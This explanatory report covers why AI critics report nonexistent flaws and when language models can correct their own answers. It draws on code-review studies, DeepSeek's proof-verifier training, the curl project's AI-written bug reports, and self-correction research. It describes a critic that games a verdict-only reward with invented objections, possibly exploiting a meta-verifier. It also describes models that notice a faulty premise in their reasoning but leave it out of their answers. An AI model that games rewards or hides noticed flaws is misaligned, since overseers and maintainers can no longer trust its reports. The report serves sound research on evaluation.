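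New mathematics has no answer key. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and it withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so the error was probably in manuscripts without such code, or in a formal statement that did not match the text. The share of manuscripts with errors is at least three in 722, because that figure counts only errors found within a day.

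## Why do critics report flaws that are not there, and what reduces this?

A critic is more likely to invent a flaw when its instructions imply that one exists, when it writes a long critique, or when it lacks the context that makes the work correct. Training can also encourage invented flaws by rewarding a correct verdict regardless of the reasons the critic gives. Checking each alleged flaw separately can remove many of the invented ones. Running the critic several times and rejecting the work if any run reports a flaw catches more real flaws but also raises more false alarms.

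### Prompts that take a flaw for granted

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python programs, half correct and half with a known bug, and asked whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The fullest prompt also asked the model to explain any no answer and then fix the code. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, the fullest prompt made every model reject more correct programs than the yes-or-no prompt did.

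| Model | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation and fix | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

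Merely asking GPT-4o for a fix seems to have raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. It also caught the four buggy programs it had been missing. The prompt told it to give the verdict before the explanation, so explaining probably did not change the verdict.

Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 explanations that came with false alarms. Of these, 48% claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would make the code fail. Another 14% added a requirement that the task did not state, 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as < where the code needed ≤, and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of these false alarms were hallucinated flaws rather than nitpicks. Newer models may differ, since nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms in the study by Kong and colleagues were nitpicks.

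*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes the same bias and a prompt that reduces it. The prompt has the model list everything the code has to do, then check the code against each item. This keeps the review focused on the stated requirements rather than style.

A prompt can also influence how many flaws a critic reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from a standard grammar-correction test, each with three to seven known errors. Some prompts stated the wrong number of errors. When the stated number rose by four, from two below the true number to two above it, the four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average. The two Gemini models barely changed their counts, but they reported too few errors under every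 prompt.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when asked whether there were any. When told there were six, it repeated that one and made up five more, four of which were nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

Simply stating that a passage had errors made little difference. But even the neutral prompt asked for a numbered list of errors and a total, which may have suggested that there were errors to find. Under that prompt, GPT-5.4 listed about seven more errors per passage than the reference did.

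Telling critics how many errors a passage contained gave them part of the answer, which made them look better than they were. In a follow-up with 83 of the passages, it raised the models' average score for counting errors by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

### Long critiques and missing context

In the work on CriticGPT, longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. Long reasoning before the answer may also lead to more false claims. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 requests for recommendations, each with a faulty premise. For example, a user might ask for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue has no information about type size. A good answer points out that this information is missing instead of recommending a book and making up its type size.

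The researchers could compare answers with reasoning length for seven of the models. Made-up facts appeared in 2.7% of answers in the tenth of cases with the shortest reasoning and 9.9% in the tenth with the longest. Between these two groups, the share of answers that identified the faulty premise, explained it correctly and handled it well fell from 47% to 18%.

Harder requests probably lead to longer reasoning, which would explain part of the difference. But good critiques still became rarer as reasoning got longer after the researchers adjusted for the model, the type of faulty premise and the length of the material. The made-up facts included details about products, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucinated flaws.

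Missing context leads to false alarms more directly, as it did for the code reviewers that Zeng and colleagues tested, but too much context can also hurt. Chen and colleagues removed irrelevant details from 400 of their cases but kept what a model needed to spot the faulty premise. The share of answers that distorted the available facts fell from 20% to 14%, and the share with made-up facts fell from about 12% to 11%. A critic seems to need the relevant context and little else, which is hard to provide when nobody knows where the flaw is.

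### Rewards for the right verdict alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek found that its method for training a proof critic could reward invented flaws. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, mathematicians first scored a set of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The critic had to describe any problems it found and then give its own score. If it followed the required format, its reward was

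R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the critic's.

The reward in this formula does not depend on the problems the critic describes. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 7 assumes the proof's conclusion. A critic that misses this error, objects to a valid step 3 and gives a score of 0 still earns the full reward. Training would make such false objections more likely.

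To close this loophole, experts also scored a set of critiques, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique. It judges whether the alleged problems exist and whether they justify the critic's score. Its rating, R_meta, then multiplies the reward:

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the critique follows the required format and 0 otherwise. If the meta-verifier gives the false objection to step 3 a rating of 0, the critic earns nothing, even though its score for the proof was right. With an average of the two ratings instead of their product, it would still have earned half the reward.

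On proofs held out of training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the critic's scores stayed the same. The critic therefore gave better reasons for its scores but became no better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. Because the critic was trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, part of the increase may reflect critiques that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. Ratings from experts would be stronger evidence that the reasons improved.

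Training a critic to give better reasons does not necessarily reduce its false alarms. When Kong and colleagues rewarded a critic for correct reasons, its false-alarm rate fell only after they also added harder examples and more valid proofs to the training data.

### Repeated checks

Suppose developers run a critic n times and reject the work if any pass objects. If each pass has recall r and false-alarm rate f, and the passes err independently, then

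recall = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 50% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate per pass, eight passes would catch 99.6% of flawed proofs but also reject 57% of sound ones.

Repeated passes of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a critic always catches 40% of flawed proofs, never catches another 40%, and catches the remaining 20% half the time. Suppose it also always rejects 5% of sound proofs, never rejects 85%, and rejects the remaining 10% half the time. One pass has 50% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, but further passes change these rates much less than they would if each pass made its mistakes independently.

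| | One pass | Eight independent passes | Eight correlated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 99.6% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 57% | 15% |

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested repeated checking on 1,000 human-graded olympiad-level proofs. In their most efficient method, the critic checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if any of these seven checks finds an error. With GPT-5-mini as the critic, this raised recall from about 66% for the whole-proof check alone to 82%, and the false-alarm rate from 8.3% to 15.0%. Repeating the whole-proof check seven times would have caught almost every flawed proof if the results were independent, but it would also have rejected about 45% of the sound ones.

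Checking progressively smaller parts of a proof was also cheaper than checking the whole proof repeatedly. On a subset of 300 proofs, a single check by GPT-5-mini cost 0.6 cents per proof and had a balanced score of 0.78. Checking progressively smaller parts cost 1.4 cents and raised the score to 0.85. Twelve checks of the whole proof cost 7.1 cents and raised it to 0.87.

Many of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms pointed to real errors that the human graders had missed. Of the 20 that the researchers examined, ten identified a critical error, six identified a minor one, and four were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Rejecting a proof after any objection is therefore much safer with a strong critic.

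Taking a majority vote over several passes reduces false alarms, but it can also miss more flaws. If a critic has 40% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, a majority vote of nine independent passes would almost never reject a sound proof, but it would catch only 27% of the flawed ones, because most passes would usually miss the flaw. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting changed their results very little, as one would expect if the passes mostly agree.

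DeepSeek combined repeated critiques with a check on each one, so that it could label new training proofs without experts. The procedure has four steps:

1. The critic writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a problem m times. The critique counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
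4. If no reported problem survives the checks, the proof receives a score of 1. In all remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Three critiques give the proof a score of 0, and the other five find nothing wrong. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three objections, the proof gets 0. If it confirms none, the proof gets 1. If it confirms only one, the procedure cannot decide.

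Using a meta-verifier to check each objection can, in principle, remove most of the false alarms that repetition adds. If each check is right 80% of the time and the checks err independently, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. If the earlier critic, with 50% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, writes eight independent critiques of each proof, and a proof is rejected when the meta-verifier confirms at least one of them, this would catch 99.4% of flawed proofs. It would also reject 4.5% of sound ones, down from 57% without the checks. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a meta-verifier built from a similar model may accept the same invented flaws.

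In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements. They also used repeated critiques on the hardest problems, searching for up to 16 rounds and stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its critiques. If each critique had an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm, a sound proof would pass all 64 only about once in 850 attempts. Such a strict rule is practical only if false alarms are rare or the system can produce many sound proofs to choose from.

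### Tests and counterexamples

Running the code can settle some complaints without another model's opinion. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and a version with the critic's suggested fix on the existing tests, and on extra tests based on the written requirement. If the original already passes and the fix improves nothing, the results don't support the complaint.

The filter may discard a correct complaint if the tests are too weak to expose the bug. Extra tests can also contain the critic's mistake, since a model that invents a requirement while reviewing code may invent the same one while writing tests.

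Developers could also require critics to give a concrete counterexample. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), a model receives a programming problem and a program known to be wrong, and must produce an input that obeys the problem's rules and makes the program fail. Requiring such an input would filter out the vague "logic error" claims that made up nearly half of Jin and Chen's false alarms, because no such input exists for a correct program.

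The requirement would also exclude reports of some real flaws, because a critic may point to the right line but be unable to construct an input that triggers the bug. Someone also has to know the correct output for that input. Outside programming, a counterexample can refute a false mathematical claim, and statistical tests can compare some models with data. Neither can show that a document has left out something important.

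### The cost to the curl project

False reports take up the time of the people who receive them, as the developers of curl found. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. For years the project paid outsiders who reported security flaws. In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, and many contained AI-written accounts of flaws that did not exist.

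Stenberg tried several ways to keep these reports out, according to LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

*curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a news story saying that Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl. An effective ban on AI would have kept those reports out too.

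The quality of the reports soon improved. In his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost every report involved AI. *New problem*, on etn.se, reports that he attributed the improvement mainly to better tools. He also pointed out that many other projects had seen it too. This makes it unlikely that ending the payments was the main cause.

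The curl team's workload did not fall when the reports improved. By May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. It stopped accepting security reports for all of July. Since October 26, it has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that others can help assess them.

In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

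| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

One claim was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The service's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count, or 91% if any real bug counts. Part of the gap arises because the curl team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

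Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code by Anthropic's Mythos model. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one, according to a summary of the post, easytool-me.pages.dev's *Mythos Finds a curl Vulnerability*. Three of the other four concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, which Stenberg often sees in reports to the project. In these cases, the critic objected because it missed the relevant context.

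One of curl's most serious flaws in years was also found with the scanning service, by an Anthropic employee in September 2026. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. AISLE says the curl project also uses AISLE's AI tool to check its code.

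Stenberg writes that reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Reports now often include a reproducer, a short program that triggers the problem, which makes an invented flaw much harder to submit. But a reproducer does not show that the problem matters, and many reports describe combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Requiring evidence seems to work better against invented flaws than against nitpicks, and someone on the team still has to read both kinds of report.

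### Flaws that models notice but leave out

Models can also notice a real flaw and fail to report it. The models in the recommendation study had no instruction to look for faulty premises. Across 400 matched pairs of requests, they objected to only 0.55% of the sound requests but caught only 49% of the faulty ones. In contrast, the code reviewers in Jin and Chen's study, which had to give a verdict, missed few flaws but raised many false alarms. The tasks are too different to compare the rates directly, but in both studies the models' instructions probably affected how readily they objected.

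Chen and colleagues compared the reasoning and final answers in 31,172 responses from seven models. In 6,625 responses, the reasoning stated that a premise was faulty but the answer did not mention it. This was 27% of the responses whose reasoning pointed out the faulty premise. The rate was 20% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Type of faulty premise | Share left out of the answer after the model noticed it |
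|---|---|
| The request lacks necessary information | 73% |
| The request contradicts itself or the data | 23% |
| The request asks for something unsafe or outside the system's abilities | 19% |
| The data cannot support the request | 12% |

In one request, a user asks which of two weight benches can hold "my weight and the plates I'm using" without giving either weight. A model may notice the gap and still recommend the stronger bench because an immediate answer seems more helpful than a question. This may be harmless when someone is choosing a bench, but a critic that fills in a missing assumption the same way will hide the flaw it should report.

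Models left out more of the problems they had noticed when their reasoning was longer. The published detection rates imply that they omitted about 19% of these problems in the tenth of cases with the shortest reasoning and about 45% in the tenth with the longest. The researchers' 6,000-token output limit may explain some of this. If the limit included the reasoning, some models may have run out of tokens before finishing their answers.

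The way a prompt presents a false premise also affects whether a model corrects it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on the same falsehoods presented in five ways, each followed by the same question and the same invitation to correct the falsehood. The model made 18 errors when the prompt took the falsehood for granted, but one to four with each of the other wordings. A critic asked to review a design "given that the sensor never fails" may therefore be less likely to point out that the sensor can fail than a critic given that assumption as a claim to check.

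## Can a model correct its own answers without outside help?

In 2023, models mostly could not correct their own answers without outside help. When they reviewed their answers to reasoning problems, they more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Many newer models do improve their answers by reviewing them, especially when the answers are easy to check, and models trained to reason at length correct many errors before they finish answering. It is less clear whether a review helps more than extra attempts that use the same amount of compute.

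Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without external feedback, such as test results, a proof checker's output or the correct answer.

### How early studies overstated the gains

Several early papers reported large improvements from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains to how the tests worked. In self-correction, a model usually answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and then answers again using the review. Some researchers had compared each answer with the official one and stopped as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

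Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without outside help. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Stopping at the right answer | One review, no help | Two reviews, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
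| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

Stopping once a model reaches the right answer would raise its score even if it were only guessing. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a model starts at 75.8% and replaces each wrong answer with a random pick from the options it has not tried, two more guesses would correct half of its errors on average and bring it to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so guessing by elimination alone could explain nearly all of its gain.

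GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop on GSM8K after two rounds of review amounts to 13 questions. But GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also scored lower on both tests after two rounds.

In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a month's supply of yogurt would cost $75. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a calculation mistake that didn't exist. The same request led it to fix a real error in a problem about gift bags, where it had subtracted the absent guests twice. Like the prompts in the previous section that assume a flaw, the request pushed the model to object whether or not the answer was wrong.

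Huang and colleagues also checked whether self-correction had an unfair advantage from using more computation. In a method called debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. With nine responses in total, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%. A majority vote among separate answers did better, reaching 88.2% with nine answers and 85.3% with six.

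The wording of the prompts also gave self-correction an advantage. One earlier study asked models to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the review prompt made clear that the passage had to include all of them. In a repeat of that test, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

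### When a second look raises accuracy

Whether a review helps depends on how many right answers it spoils and how many wrong ones it fixes. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, h the share of right answers that the review spoils, and g the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The formula that Xie and colleagues used for repeated revision then gives the accuracy after the review as

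a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g.

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)g − ah. Accuracy therefore rises only if

(1 − a)g > ah, or g/h > a/(1 − a).

A model that is right half the time gains accuracy by revising its answers if the share of wrong answers it corrects is larger than the share of right answers it makes wrong. At 80% accuracy, the first share has to be more than four times the second. At GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, it has to be more than about 21 times the second, because there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one.

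GPT-4's accuracy fell four percentage points in the first round of self-correction, so it must have changed at least 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. At that rate, it would have had to fix 89% of its wrong answers to keep its original accuracy.

The formula also shows how accurate a model has to be when it reviews its own answers. Suppose it detects 60% of its wrong answers and corrects half of those, so that g is 30%. At 95.5% accuracy, a review would help only if it changed fewer than 1.4% of the right answers to wrong ones. Most of the false-alarm rates in earlier sections are far higher, although a model can raise a false alarm and still keep its answer.

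If g and h stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles at

g / (g + h),

the point where fixes and spoiled answers balance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit and compared it with the results of repeated revision by eight models, most of them small. The starting accuracy does not appear in the limit. To test this, they set the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's first answers to values from 0% to 100%. After repeated revision, its accuracy moved towards the same value each time, so even a perfect set of answers got worse.

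The prompt can change the limit that a model's accuracy approaches over repeated rounds of self-correction. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, this limit was below the model's starting accuracy, and its score fell with each round.

GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA also looks like an effect of the prompt. If the model spoiled right answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates in both rounds, its scores imply rates of about 64% and 46%. Under that assumption, it was more likely to end up right if it started out wrong (about 46%) than if it started out right (about 36%). This would happen if the model treated a request to find problems as a sign to switch answers.

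Yang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". The theory does not determine how often a model fixes its wrong answers or spoils its right ones. A model that fixed 30% of its wrong answers and spoiled 1% of its right ones in each round would settle at about 97% accuracy.

The assumption of constant rates can also fail, as it did in the CTRL experiments. It fits the tests by Yang and colleagues better, because the model received only the question and its latest answer in each round, so each round was much like the last.

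If an outside checker protects every right answer, h is zero. Accuracy after t rounds is then

1 − (1 − g)ᵗ(1 − a),

which approaches 100% as long as g is above zero. A model that starts at 50% and fixes only a tenth of its wrong answers each time would reach 83% after ten rounds. This is why the early studies looked so promising, since the official answer served as a perfect checker.

### Plans and puzzles with a reliable checker

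Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's judgement of its own work with that of ordinary programs that check solutions without error. They gave it 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
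- In Blocksworld, it plans a series of moves that rearranges blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning task with obscure names for the objects and actions.

In the self-critique set-up, GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticised it in a separate query. If it found fault with the solution, it tried again with the full history of attempts and criticisms, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's judgement with the checking program. In one version the program reported only that the solution was wrong, and in another it named the first error. In a third version, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the original question up to 15 times, stopping when the program accepted a solution.

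| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Program gives verdict only | Program names first error | Repeated attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

False alarms caused most of the harm. GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so it discarded good solutions and often had a worse one when the rounds ran out. When criticising colourings, it cited links that did not exist. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

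The exception was Blocksworld, where self-critique added 15 points, though the checking program added more. GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones, and because most of its first plans were wrong, it had more chances to fix a plan than to spoil one.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a reliable checker. This fits the results on three of the tasks. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 benefited from precise criticism that was true and that it could act on. It reached 87% when told its first error, compared with 60% when told only whether its answer was correct and 72% with 25 attempts and no feedback.

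Majority voting, which did well on GSM8K, improved accuracy on these tasks by almost nothing. The most common of 15 answers was right 6% of the time in Game of 24 and 42% in Blocksworld. Voting works only if one right answer appears more often than any wrong one, and these problems have many possible solutions, so the right answers may split the vote.

Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research on self-correction in 2024. According to the summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), they found no earlier work in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction.

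### Neutral prompts

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that Huang and colleagues had used unfair conditions. Asking a model to "find problems", they said, hints that its answer is wrong. Liu's team instead asked the model in neutral terms to verify its answer, and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero.

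In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "field" to a CommonSenseQA question about where to find a snake in tall grass. When prompted to find problems and improve its answer, it reasoned that snakes also live elsewhere and switched to "tropical forest". With the neutral prompt, it kept "field".

The new conditions prevented the collapse but produced very small gains. On CommonSenseQA's 1,221 questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00% in one set-up and to 76.49% in another, net gains of one and seven questions. In a third set-up, where the review asked for reasoning but the first prompt did not, accuracy rose from 75.35% to 75.92%. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt gave the same 75.92% without any review, as Huang and colleagues would have predicted.

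A model can lose accuracy when reviewing its own answers even with a neutral prompt and zero temperature. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 at zero temperature with a prompt that said the answer could be correct or incorrect, and its accuracy on CommonSenseQA still fell from 64.0% to 37.5%. With a similarly neutral prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200.

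### Errors that look like someone else's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because nothing prompts it to use what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by showing models the same error in two places. In one version, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and suggests 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter inserts 3 into the model's reply. In the published example, the model corrects the user but not its own reply.

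Tsui measures this "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when errors appear in its own replies instead of in users' messages. For example, if a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of those in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

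Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3%, so the models had much of the knowledge they needed. Because every item in this test contained an error, the result shows that "Wait" raises g, the share of wrong answers fixed, but not how it affects h. A model that doubted all its answers might also change some right ones to wrong ones, as Llama 3 8B did when asked whether it was sure.

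The inserted errors also make the problem look easier to solve than it is. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models knew enough to catch those errors but had left them in their own work. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or needed a different prompt.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's reasoning and asked it to check its work. They also tested versions that presented the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. They counted a correction only if the agent explicitly rejected the claim.

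In mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected a false claim that appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 40% to 90% when the claim came from a user. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of 12 tests, though each had only 30 items. Part of the improvement came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, which gave the model something definite to reject.

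The agents often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false claim. Relabelling the claim therefore exposed errors more than it improved answers. An unmentioned false claim stays in the text, which matters to anyone who uses the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Training a model to correct itself

Some models correct errors in their own reasoning without being asked. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues stopped each model 100 tokens into a solution. Another model then altered the text, for example by changing a decimal point or an operation. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

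In one case, the problem said that a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B carried on with the wrong rate for a moment, noticed that the problem gave a different one, and recalculated. On GSM8K, the models' ability to recover varied widely:

| Model | Right answers, undisturbed | Right answers after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
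| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their test may have been easy to spot. Many contradicted a number in the question, while a model's natural errors often come from misunderstanding the problem. Like Tsui's test, theirs included no correct solutions that the models could have made wrong.

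DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a type of model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Chains that correct a mistake earn more reward than chains that carry on from it, so this training favours self-correction even if nobody writes an example of it.

Tsui found further evidence that training affects whether a model corrects itself. The median number of words such as "Wait" and "However" was zero in ordinary training examples, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of examples written by reasoning models. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model also improved on mathematics, although nearly all the examples were about other subjects.

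Developers can also train a model to correct itself. SCoRe, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, does this with reinforcement learning over several turns, according to *AhaPro* (2026). The aim is to raise g without raising h, which is hard to do with a prompt alone.

Models trained to correct their own answers need no outside help when they answer, but their developers usually needed an answer key to train them. Self-correction is therefore likely to be weakest on tasks without an answer key. For instance, DeepSeek found that its later proof-writing model overrated its own proofs.

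### What newer models have changed

The 2023 claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is out of date for some models and tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models on six sets of problems and found an overall gain from self-correction on each. The gains were largest on SAT, where self-correction removed about two-thirds of the models' errors on average. SAT is a logic puzzle in which the model sets variables to true or false to make a long formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check.

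Readers can calculate g and h from the published results. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions.

| Model and test | First answer right | Wrong answers fixed (g) | Right answers spoiled (h) | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
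| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open-ended | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple-choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple-choice | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple-choice | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

In SAT, the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one because they could check their answers against the formula. On HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 6.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. This gain is not evidence that the model can recognise its errors. If it kept revising its answers at these rates, its accuracy would level off at only about 22%.

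Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with extra attempts using the same amount of computation, which was one of the main requirements set out in the 2023 paper. A rough calculation can partly make up for this on SAT. If Mistral Large had made two independent attempts at each puzzle and a perfect judge had picked the better one, it would have solved at most 57% of them. It solved 65% after one review, so the first attempt seems to have helped it find a better one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same ceiling is 94%, about what it reached. A review may use more computation than a first attempt, so this calculation does not settle whether self-correction works better than extra attempts when both use the same amount.

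Within BBEH, gains also tended to be larger on tasks whose answers were rated easier to verify. Two models rated each task, and the rank correlation between ratings and gains was 0.65. Scores rose little or fell on tasks such as recommending a film. In Codenames, a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.

A model's ability affects the two rates differently. Strong models leave fewer errors to fix, and those errors may be harder. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. But models can be too weak to benefit. Mistral Large gained nothing from revising its guesses in Wordle, another word game. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that among small models, including reasoning models, longer self-correction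 was associated with lower accuracy.

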